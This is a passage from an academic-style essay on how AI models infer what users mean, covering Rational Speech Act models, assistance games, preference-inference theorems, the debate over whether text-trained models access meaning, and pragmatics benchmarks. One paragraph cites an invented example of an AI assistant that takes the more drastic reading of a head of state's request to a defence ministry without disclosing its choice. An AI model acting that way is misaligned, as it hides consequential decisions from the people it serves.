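The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model uses probabilities instead of rough ratings. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) sets out the basic version, which has three parts.

The first is an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows which meanings each phrase fits and nothing else. If a phrase *u* fits |*u*| meanings, the literal listener divides the probability equally between them:

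$$L_0(m\mid u)=\begin{cases}1/|u| & \text{if } u \text{ fits } m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second is a *speaker*, who has a meaning *m* in mind and tends to choose phrases that would lead the literal listener to it:

$$S(u\mid m)=\frac{L_0(m\mid u)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{u'}L_0(m\mid u')^{\alpha}}$$

The sum covers all the phrases the speaker might have used. The rationality parameter *α* sets how strongly the speaker favours more informative phrases.

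The third is the *pragmatic listener*, who stands for the real hearer. This listener reasons backwards from the phrase to the meaning, using Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(m\mid u)=\frac{S(u\mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'}S(u\mid m')\,P(m')}$$

*P*(*m*) is the prior, the probability the listener gave to each meaning before hearing the phrase.

Suppose the user in the draft example wants the letter either corrected or rewritten, and considers only two phrases. "Clean up" fits both meanings, while "proofread" fits only corrections. The literal listener gives each meaning a probability of 1/2 on hearing "clean up", and is certain that the user wants corrections on hearing "proofread". With *α* set to 1, a speaker who wants corrections is therefore twice as likely to say "proofread" as "clean up". A speaker who wants a rewrite can only say "clean up".

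| What the speaker wants | Says "clean up" | Says "proofread" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A rewrite | 1 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener that starts with equal priors and hears "clean up" assigns a probability of 0.75 to rewriting and 0.25 to correcting. The words fit both meanings equally well, but a user who wanted corrections would probably have said "proofread".

Now suppose the listener has found that most people who paste in a draft want corrections, and so gives that meaning a prior of 0.8. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure for "clean up" gives 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, for correcting and 0.2 × 1 for rewriting. Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.57 and 0.43. The user's words and the listener's reasoning are the same as before, but correcting is now the likelier reading, as it is in this example whenever its prior is above 0.75.

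A prior can also draw on the rest of the message, such as the number of typing errors in the draft.

The result also depends on how carefully the listener thinks users choose their words. If *α* is 2 and the prior on correcting is still 0.8, rewriting becomes the likelier reading again, at 0.56, because a more careful user who wanted corrections would rarely say "clean up". The inference to rewriting also came partly from an artificially short list of phrases. If the user could also have said "rewrite", which fits only the second meaning, hearing "clean up" leaves the listener's prior unchanged.

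### How well this describes people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, each of whom saw three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group also bet on which object the speaker meant, but they didn't know the word the speaker had used. Their bets measured the prior, since they showed which objects people expected a speaker to mention.

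The second and third groups' bets were only weakly correlated (0.19). But when the researchers combined the third group's bets with the model's speaker, the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the second group's bets. The correlation was still 0.87 after leaving out the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

This is good evidence that people's average judgements in a very small world follow the model, but it doesn't explain where the prior comes from. Frank and Goodman say there is no way to calculate in advance which objects will be salient, which is why they measured salience. The reader of a request like "clean this up" also isn't given a list of three possible meanings to choose from.

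Real speakers are also less considerate than the model's speaker. In their 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank acknowledge evidence that speakers are egocentric and make mistakes, often under time pressure. They present RSA as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, and allow that the assumption may be optimistic. If a user typed the first phrase that came to mind, the assistant cannot infer anything from the fact that they didn't write "proofread".

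### Assistants that infer goals

Alignment researchers use the same reasoning to infer goals from any kind of behaviour. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot has to infer it from the person's actions, which can include typed instructions. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which assistants should infer users' goals and users should act in ways that make those goals easy to infer.

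Users might not try to help a hearer infer what they mean. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a *literal* human, who simply pursues the goal, from a *pedagogic* one, who acts to teach the robot what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes it is dealing with.

In their example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching someone walk to a destination. If it is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes a literal human and starts from equal priors calculates a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes a pedagogic human calculates a probability of one, and is wrong if the grass was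 allowed and the person happened to prefer the pavement.

Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is the worse one to risk. Their proof ranks the four possible pairs by shared payoff, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The ranking follows almost directly from the definitions. The pedagogic robot is defined as the best partner for a pedagogic human, and the literal robot as the best partner for a literal human. When the robot is literal, a human who teaches it does at least as well as one who doesn't. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

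They also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants, the teachers, knew that another person would learn from their route. As the proof predicts, the literal robot inferred which colours lost points more accurately from the teachers than the pedagogic robot did from the other participants. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teachers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. It made no difference when the robot estimated how pedagogic each person was.

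Literal robots have a different weakness, according to Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move towards the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two good moves towards the other shape. If the robot's prior on the wanted shape is *b*, then after seeing the block at the side, a literal robot that expects the person to make only good moves raises this to

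$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When *b* is below one third, the result is below one half, so a robot that starts by giving the wrong shape a probability above two thirds will build that shape no matter which move the person makes.

The draft example has the same structure. A user who wants a rewrite can only say "clean up", while a user who wants corrections can say either that or one other phrase. A literal assistant that starts out more than two-thirds sure that the user wants corrections will make corrections whichever phrase the user chooses.

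A pedagogic robot can avoid this problem. It reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have made the move that fits only that shape, so the block at the side must be a signal. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, where each goal can have its own distinguishing action, the person can convey any goal whatever the robot first believed. They think this matters even when the robot's model of the person is inaccurate, because it makes the robot more responsive to the person's actions.

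The two papers emphasize different goals. A pedagogic assistant may misread casual users more often but still be easier to correct for users who make an effort to be understood. The trap is also easier to avoid in most requests made in words than with blocks, since a user can type "rewrite the whole thing".

### Goals and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

All these models assume something about how people's desires lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this assumption cannot be derived from any amount of observation.

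They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The resulting behaviour, or policy, is *π*:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only the person's behaviour *π* and has to work out both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants. The result holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will do, so more data won't help.

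If a user always asks for clear, polite letters, three explanations fit every message they will ever send. The user may want such letters and be sensible about getting them, may want nothing and type the requests out of habit, or may want rude, muddled letters and always ask for the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Describing a planner that ignores rewards takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. The program for the perverse user is hardly longer than the one for the sensible user, because it only has to reverse both what the user wants and how they pursue it. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases is longer. The argument assumes a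 "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account was very short, but that would be a strange basis for inferring intentions.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that observation alone can't justify. The draft example shows the problem on a small scale. Changing *α* from 1 to 2 changed which reading was more likely, even though the prior and what the user typed stayed the same.

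One reply is to assume as little as possible and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores how an assistant might estimate people's biases by watching them perform many tasks. The paper accepts that some added assumptions are necessary, because otherwise the assistant might conclude that a person is trying to achieve the worst possible outcome. The theorem still holds, but it is less alarming because a few plausible assumptions may be enough for the assistant to learn much of the rest.

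*Human irrationality* (2021) found that an irrational person, if modelled correctly, can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. For example, someone who always overreacts to small faults tells an observer more about which faults they notice. But it also found that treating a systematically biased person as merely erratic can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the prior.

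The theorem also applies to human observers, who still infer one another's goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree, which suggests that they share the necessary assumptions. Anyone who uses the theorem against language models therefore has to explain why a model can't share them too. A model's training text contains many explanations of what people wanted and where they went wrong. Treating those explanations as evidence about goals is itself an assumption, but one that most developers and users would accept.

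Communicative intentions are also easier to infer than goals in general, because users choose their words to make them recognisable. The perverse user, who means the opposite of every request, would soon have to stop making requests. A person's further goals and standing preferences are under no such pressure to match what an observer would guess, so the theorem remains a serious difficulty for an assistant that tries to infer them.

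### Whose expectations a model has

If a hearer's inference depends so heavily on assumptions about speakers, it matters where a language model gets them. Developers can only infer a model's assumptions from how it responds, because it has no table of priors to look up. Researchers have begun to use RSA to study them.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used an extended RSA model in which speakers want to inform, be kind and make a certain impression. In one scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. People who are trying to be both informative and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", and a listener who didn't account for kindness would overrate the cake.

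The researchers asked language models to choose what the expert would say and worked out which goals best explained the choices. They then trained eight versions of open models, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The starting model had a larger lasting effect than the feedback or the method, which suggests that later training may only partly change a model's existing habits. But both starting models had already had instruction training, so the difference between them can't be attributed to their original training text alone. The study also tested what models choose to say, which is only indirect evidence of how they interpret requests.

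*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) studies how clues are chosen and interpreted in a party game. One player gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites, and another guesses the number. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), the clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76.3 on average. The researchers used a language model as RSA's literal listener and had it write the alternative clues, which earlier users of RSA had found hard to supply for open-ended language. Adding RSA improved the models' choice of clues but did not significantly improve their guesses.

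People's guesses also varied more than the models' did. A model can match the average reader quite well and still be too sure that a particular user means what the average reader would. The average depends on who is in the sample, and everyone who played the game lived in the United States and spoke fluent English.

When a speaker and a hearer start from different background assumptions, both can reason well and still end up with different meanings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) gives an invented example in which a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry. The request doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious to the head of state. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading, and its reply doesn't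 show that it made a choice.

The stakes are lower with a letter, but a model's mistakes may still affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose four in five users who write "clean this up" want corrections, and an assistant always corrects. It will be right 80% of the time, but it will always be wrong for the other users if they consistently mean something else by the phrase, perhaps because that is how people talk in their office or family.

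## Whether a system trained on text can have access to meaning

A model with mistaken expectations about speakers might still know what their words mean. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text can't learn what words mean. If they are right, the sceptic has the strong claim that the recoverability argument needs, because a reader who doesn't know what "letter" or "send" means is hardly better placed than the shopper who takes something off the shelf at random.

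Researchers disagree about whether a system trained on text can have access to meaning. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

By "form", Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. By "meaning", they mean a relation *M* between expressions and communicative intents:

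$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of things a speaker might intend to convey. A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* when a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*, and a hearer understands *e* by finding the right *i*. This intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next, but they think it too needs a connection to the world.

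Their argument can be set out like this:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
- A language model learns from form alone.
- Form alone doesn't give a learner what it needs to work out that relation.
- Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning.

They illustrate the third step with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

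Bender and Koller think the octopus could impersonate B for a while without being caught. It could exchange pleasantries because it has overheard many of them. When A invents a catapult for coconuts and sends the building instructions, the octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it can reply that this is a splendid idea, because B used to say similar things. A may well be satisfied, in Bender and Koller's view because A alone gives the reply a meaning.

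Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail to pass for a human when a bear attacks A. A has only a couple of sticks and begs B for a way to use them. The octopus can't help because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. Bender and Koller made the octopus brilliant so that nobody could blame the failure on a lack of intelligence.

But the octopus's failure to help A may not show that it lacks access to meaning. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, points out that most people couldn't help A either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are world-class at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could give A excellent advice, even though it would have received only more text and no new kind of input.

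This is a good objection to using the bear as a *test*. The octopus in the original story lacked information about bears, but text can supply that, and today's assistants have read enough of it to answer A's question. Bender and Koller could reply that the better-informed octopus still doesn't know what it is talking about. But then, as Gubelmann says, the complaint no longer concerns anything the octopus fails to do. Philosophers may still reasonably care about it, but A has less reason to, having received good advice about the bear.

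### Whose intention is in question

People who say that language models have no access to communicative intent may mean that a model has no communicative intentions of its own, so that nobody means anything by its output. Or they may mean that it can't identify the communicative intentions of the people who write to it. Intent alignment requires a model to identify users' intentions, but it doesn't obviously require the model to mean anything by its replies.

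*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes that a flying mammal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when her hearers have good reason to interpret her differently. When a model produces the same sentence with no such intention, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

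They extend this to all expressions, arguing that sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and could belong to any number of languages. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she may be speaking British English about a car or Canadian English about footwear, and her intention determines which. But she can't intend just anything, because she needs some reason to think her audience will recognise her intention.

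Even if this is correct, it poses little problem for intent alignment. The message in the draft example comes from a person, who has the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. The same is true of the finished letter once the user has read and sent it. If the assistant has added a sentence about something in the boot, the user decides whether to adopt it and what to mean by it. Leighton similarly argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that when people ask a model to draft emails, the communicative intentions are plainly there, though not necessarily inside the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from output that is strictly meaningless.

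They also say that models can't interpret the communicative intentions of others, but they rely on Bender and Koller for this claim. Bender and Koller's argument does apply to the user's intentions, because they define understanding as getting from an expression to the intent behind it. A system that couldn't learn how expressions relate to intents couldn't identify what anybody meant by a prompt.

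Two well-known replies to the sceptics also mostly concern output. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student, Luke, who texts the sentence just after reading it in a short article that mistakenly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

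Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the philosophical view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches by "beech", relying on other people to know the difference. A model's words may likewise refer because of the history of the text it learned from. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deferring to other people can replace intentions. The history of the word "bat" leads back to both animals and sporting equipment, so that history alone can't determine which one a speaker means.

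Even if the externalist reply is right, it shows only that a model's words can refer. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a word gets its reference from its history, whether or not the speaker has any access to that history. They note that Bender and Koller were asking a different question, whether a model can *learn* how forms relate to the world. A model's word "beech" could refer to beeches without the model being any good at working out what a user wants done about one.

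Leighton objects that the sceptics make Grice's elaborate intentions a condition of taking part in language. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending anyone to recognise an intention, a point on which Leighton also cites Attah (2025). People say "How's it going?" without trying to produce any particular belief, and a judge's "I hereby sentence you" depends more on the judge's office than on a private state of mind. Moore's simpler account of communication also supports this objection. This argument, too, mainly defends the model as a speaker, but it also helps with identifying users' intentions, because a hearer has less to identify if speakers don't always have several layers of intention.

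### Writing in the sand

A hard case for any theory that ties meaning to intention comes from literary criticism. In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine that someone walking along a beach finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand. The walker can read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

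The walker now has to explain the marks. If the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost is at work, the marks have an author. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels hold that they only look like words and are not an authorless poem. Then a small submarine surfaces offshore and people in lab coats climb out, delighted that their experiment has worked. The marks have an author again, so on this view they are language after all.

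Many readers will resist this, because the walker can still say what the second stanza means in English, and could translate it into French before anyone has found out about the submarine. The natural response is to use Grice's distinction between what a sentence means in general and what somebody means by it. A sentence can have the first kind of meaning without having a speaker each time it occurs. Knapp and Michaels reject the distinction, and anyone who agrees with them will say that the walker only imagines what the words *would* mean if someone had written them.

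A model's output differs from the marks left by the wave because it depends at every point on what people have written. The wave's marks match Wordsworth's poem by coincidence, and would have been the same if he had never written a line. Mandelkern and Linzen see the same difference between Luke and the ants, although Knapp and Michaels would still ask who intended the words, rather than where they came from.

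When a user writes to an assistant, however, the model is in the walker's position and the prompt is the writing in the sand. Nearly always, somebody wrote the prompt and meant something by it, but the words can't establish this by themselves. The poem's two stanzas are equally good English, and the walker's opinion changed because of a wave and then a submarine. Similarly, a model may be unable to tell whether "clean this up" came from a script that runs every night or from a worried tenant. This is a reason to give models more information about where messages come from, but not a reason to think that they can't interpret the messages people do write.

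### What text reveals about its authors

So the third step in Bender and Koller's argument matters most for intent alignment. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, attacks it by asking how a body of text comes to exist. Authors have beliefs *B* and desires *D*, which lead them to form a communicative intention *I*, which they express in an utterance *U*:

$$(B,D)\rightarrow I\rightarrow U$$

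A language model receives only *U*, but predicting the rest of a document is easier with some idea of what its author believes and wants. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes that these vegetables are sentient, so the model can't rely on common opinion and has to predict what else someone with this belief would say.

Andreas built a toy version of the problem, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without naming the author or the kind of author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. The new articles contradicted one another, but 31% of them were consistent with the first kind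 of author and 33% with the second, close to the proportions in the training articles. The network's internal state halfway through an article also predicted the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

The network therefore learned something about authors that no article stated. This refutes the idea that form contains no information about the minds that produced it, but it doesn't show that the network knew what any statement was about. If "Cats are mammals" had been replaced with a string of digits, the network would have learned just as well which statements go together.

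Andreas describes what models infer as approximate and partial. A model trained on the work of many authors has no single set of beliefs, and different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same text, so a model may learn the wrong combination. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same difficulty about wants and biases. But a rough estimate of an author's goals can still be useful. In one experiment that Andreas describes, researchers asked models questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

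Form can also be evidence of what words refer to. *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives an example in which "snark" probably means fur and "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If "snark" turns up whenever "gavagai" does, the rabbit becomes more likely. The evidence is only which words occur together, but it works because people were writing about a world in which rabbits have fur and cooked meals usually don't. It also depends on already having some idea of what "snark" means, which Bender and Koller could say the octopus lacks.

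*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan and Yang, 2026) is a more surprising demonstration of how much form reveals. Lupyan and Yang replaced the content words in ordinary English passages with invented ones, in the manner of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", but kept endings such as "-ed", small words such as "the" and "with", numerals and punctuation. For example, "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". They then asked models to translate the passages back into normal English.

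The main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 150 passages, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. Lupyan and Yang scored each translation with a program that represents texts as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to a randomly chosen passage of the same genre. Individual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.99.

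The highest-scoring passage came from *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in the model's training data, but memorization doesn't explain all of the results. Lupyan and Yang also compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics, each pairing a text from the training data with an unpublished student essay. The training texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. One essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored 0.54.

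Another version replaced every content word with "BLANK", removing even the information about which words recurred. Average accuracy was no lower, though it varied more between passages. One of the blanked-out passages explained that federal law overrides state law, using the example of a Massachusetts law about labels on hearing aids. A model recovered the legal principle and even Massachusetts, but put the labels on cigarette packets.

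The study shows that the arrangement of words constrains their content far more than most people would guess. But it is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it looks. The models were translating damaged English into English, which they had already learned, so they never had to connect words with anything outside language. Also, models trained only to predict text couldn't do the task at all. Those further trained to follow instructions did it badly, and only "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, succeeded. The results therefore don't show what models can learn from form alone.

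The results are more encouraging for recovering a user's intention, since hardly any prompt is as obscure as a page of blanks. The hearing aids are still a warning that a model can reconstruct the kind of thing an author was saying, fill in a detail from similar texts, and produce fluent text that is wrong about the one point the author cared about. The similarity measure is also poor at catching this. Lupyan and Yang found that translations with the right gist and wrong details could score the same as ones with the wrong gist and some correct details.

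### Meaning as relations and as norms

Other critics of Bender and Koller reject their starting point, that meaning is a relation between words and things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning depends largely on its conceptual role, which is how the concept behind the word relates to other concepts. Their best example is "postage stamp". You can imagine stamps that are made of glass, are too small to see, or sprout wings and carry the letter themselves. You have never seen such things, but you would recognise them as stamps because you know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered.

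Text is full of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can infer the concepts that produced a text, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the moon's movements. Whether a given model has done so depends on its internal states and can't be determined from its training data. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but it has other parts. People are often in the same position. They knew a good deal about water before anyone discovered its chemical composition.

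This is persuasive for words like "stamp", and also for "draft", "send" and "clean up". A model that knows how drafts relate to final versions, and what people complain about in bad ones, knows most of what it needs to edit a letter. But the theory has a familiar weakness, which is that a network of concepts might be coherent and still not connect to anything outside itself. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026) describes this worry as a merry-go-round, where words and definitions lead only to other words and definitions and never reach the world. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. They also acknowledge that models lack some knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, which is a significant gap for an assistant.

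Gubelmann holds that words get their meaning from the norms that govern their use in a community. By convention, English speakers may use "this is a dog" to claim that something is a dog, and may not use "tkr br drkg" to claim anything. On this view, the word "dog" needs no further link to the animal. People who follow norms leave patterns in their writing, so a model can learn the norms from text. Gubelmann therefore expects no limit in principle to what models can do with language. Models' progress since 2020 fits this prediction better than Bender and Koller's.

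In the draft example, an assistant can use norms to work out much of what the user means. By the norms of English, "Can you clean this up?" is usually a request, and by the norms of editing, the editor doesn't change the author's argument. But a user who follows every norm could still mean either the spelling or the tone.

Bender took her criticism of AI to a wider audience in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna. In her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she restates the octopus argument and adds that conventional meaning is only the first step in understanding. In one example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and B replies, "I didn't say that." Knowing English is enough for A to understand that B is saying it is raining. A has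 to reason further to work out what B has committed to, and further still to decide what to do.

Bender describes communication as a joint activity in which people use language to convey and understand intentions. She allows that people also do this through writing, where they can't check or correct their understanding as they go. They manage by imagining the mind behind the text. This concession is important for the recoverability argument because it means that a reader can recover intentions from text. But Bender denies that a system could acquire this skill from text.

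Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that language is something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake, so no collection of text could capture it. They count tones, gestures, hesitations and what people leave unsaid as part of language, and conclude that current models can't be linguistic agents in the way humans are. That may be right, and it explains why transcripts can be so hard to follow. But an assistant doesn't have to be that sort of agent to interpret a written request, since the user already had to write it without gestures.

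In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) doubts that understanding divides neatly into levels, with the arrangement of signs first, then word meaning, then speakers' intentions. Both sides of the debate can fall into this assumption, and Gvoždiak notes that many thought experiments place computers at the lowest level. If each level depended on the one before, a system that failed at word meaning would also fail at intentions. But people often use intentions to work out word meaning, as when someone guesses what an unfamiliar word means from what the speaker is evidently trying to do. Similarly, a model with an incomplete grasp of "coconut" may still recognise that A wants praise for the catapult.

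### Systems that learn from more than form

Bender and Koller's second step, that language models learn from form alone, was a fair description of GPT-3, the model that answered a request for a story with more story assignments. It doesn't describe current assistants. Bender and Koller said that a learner might acquire meaning from form combined with other evidence, to the extent that the evidence reflects what speakers intend. One of their examples without such evidence was a model that learns from Java programs but never sees what they do, and they thought it unreasonable to expect this model to work out a program's output. Developers now train models by running the code the models write and rewarding code that passes tests, so these models do learn from what programs do.

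Human feedback is the most relevant addition because the rankings by OpenAI's labellers reflected their views of what users meant. A model trained on those rankings has therefore learned from evidence about the relation between language and communicative intention, which Bender and Koller say is missing from form alone. This evidence is second-hand, since the labellers were guessing, but so is much of what people learn about one another. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) accordingly treats plain language models and chatbots trained on feedback as separate cases, so someone can consistently hold that one understands and the other does not.

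*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that human feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world well enough to give them content, even if the model has processed only text. It also argues that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A picture of a coconut, which seems to be exactly what the octopus was missing, reaches a model as another set of numbers, and the model could learn which numbers go with which words without either being *about* coconuts. Gubelmann recalls that critics of the philosopher John Searle proposed a similar remedy in the 1980s. Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding Chinese. The critics suggested putting the man inside a robot with cameras, and the usual answer is that he would only receive more signals he didn't understand.

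Looking back at the paper later, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models now more often handle images and use tools, and that training after the initial stage has become more central to their abilities. Tools change the octopus's situation more than images do. An assistant that searches a user's files, edits one and gets an error message has acted on something outside the conversation and learned the result. If the octopus could act on A's island and observe the results, it would soon find out which of its beliefs about rope were wrong.

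The argument from form therefore supports scepticism much less than it first seemed to. Text contains some evidence of what its writers believe and want, and current models also learn from other evidence. An assistant still can't work out from this evidence who "her" is in the draft example. A human stranger with ordinary experience of people and letters would also have to ask, so the model's lack of such experience doesn't explain the problem.

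## Evidence on whether models grasp what users mean

If text contains as much evidence of its writers' intentions as it seems to, models trained on text should be fairly good at working out what a speaker meant. Researchers usually test this by giving a model one message and a short description of the situation. Scores on these tests have risen quickly but are hard to interpret, because someone has to decide what the speaker meant before the answers can be marked.

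Several later studies build on *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), in which Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models understand implicature. Suppose someone asks, "Are you coming out tonight?" and gets the reply, "I have an exam tomorrow." The model has to say whether the reply means yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-3 was right 57.7% of the time. Only models trained on examples of instructions and good responses clearly beat guessing.

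### Indirect replies and questions in context

Newer models do much better. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran the test in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, and a model with 32 billion parameters scored 75.5% after being trained only to predict text. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, report 86% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, even with its step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum.

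Cao and colleagues also tested irony, humour and replies that break one of Grice's maxims, each with both short scenarios written for the test and dialogue adapted from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. In English, Gemini scored at least 97% on all three with the written scenarios. With the sitcom dialogue, it scored 95% on irony, 87% on maxims and 78% on humour. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, scored 75% on maxims with the written scenarios and 47% with the sitcom dialogue.

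Gemini may have scored lower on humour without misunderstanding anyone, because the correct answer is the punchline the scriptwriters used, and a reader can follow a scene but prefer a different joke. The fall on maxims is more worrying, especially as the models' mistakes in dialogue were literal readings more often than people's mistakes were. One likely reason for the difference is that people who write test scenarios include only the details that bear on the answer, which users of assistants don't do.

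*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the wording of a question the same and changes the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is busy gaming, he is telling her off. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, it suggests that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses between five comments that the speaker might be implying. On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while people averaged 88%. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the difficult items partly because models and people disagreed about them.

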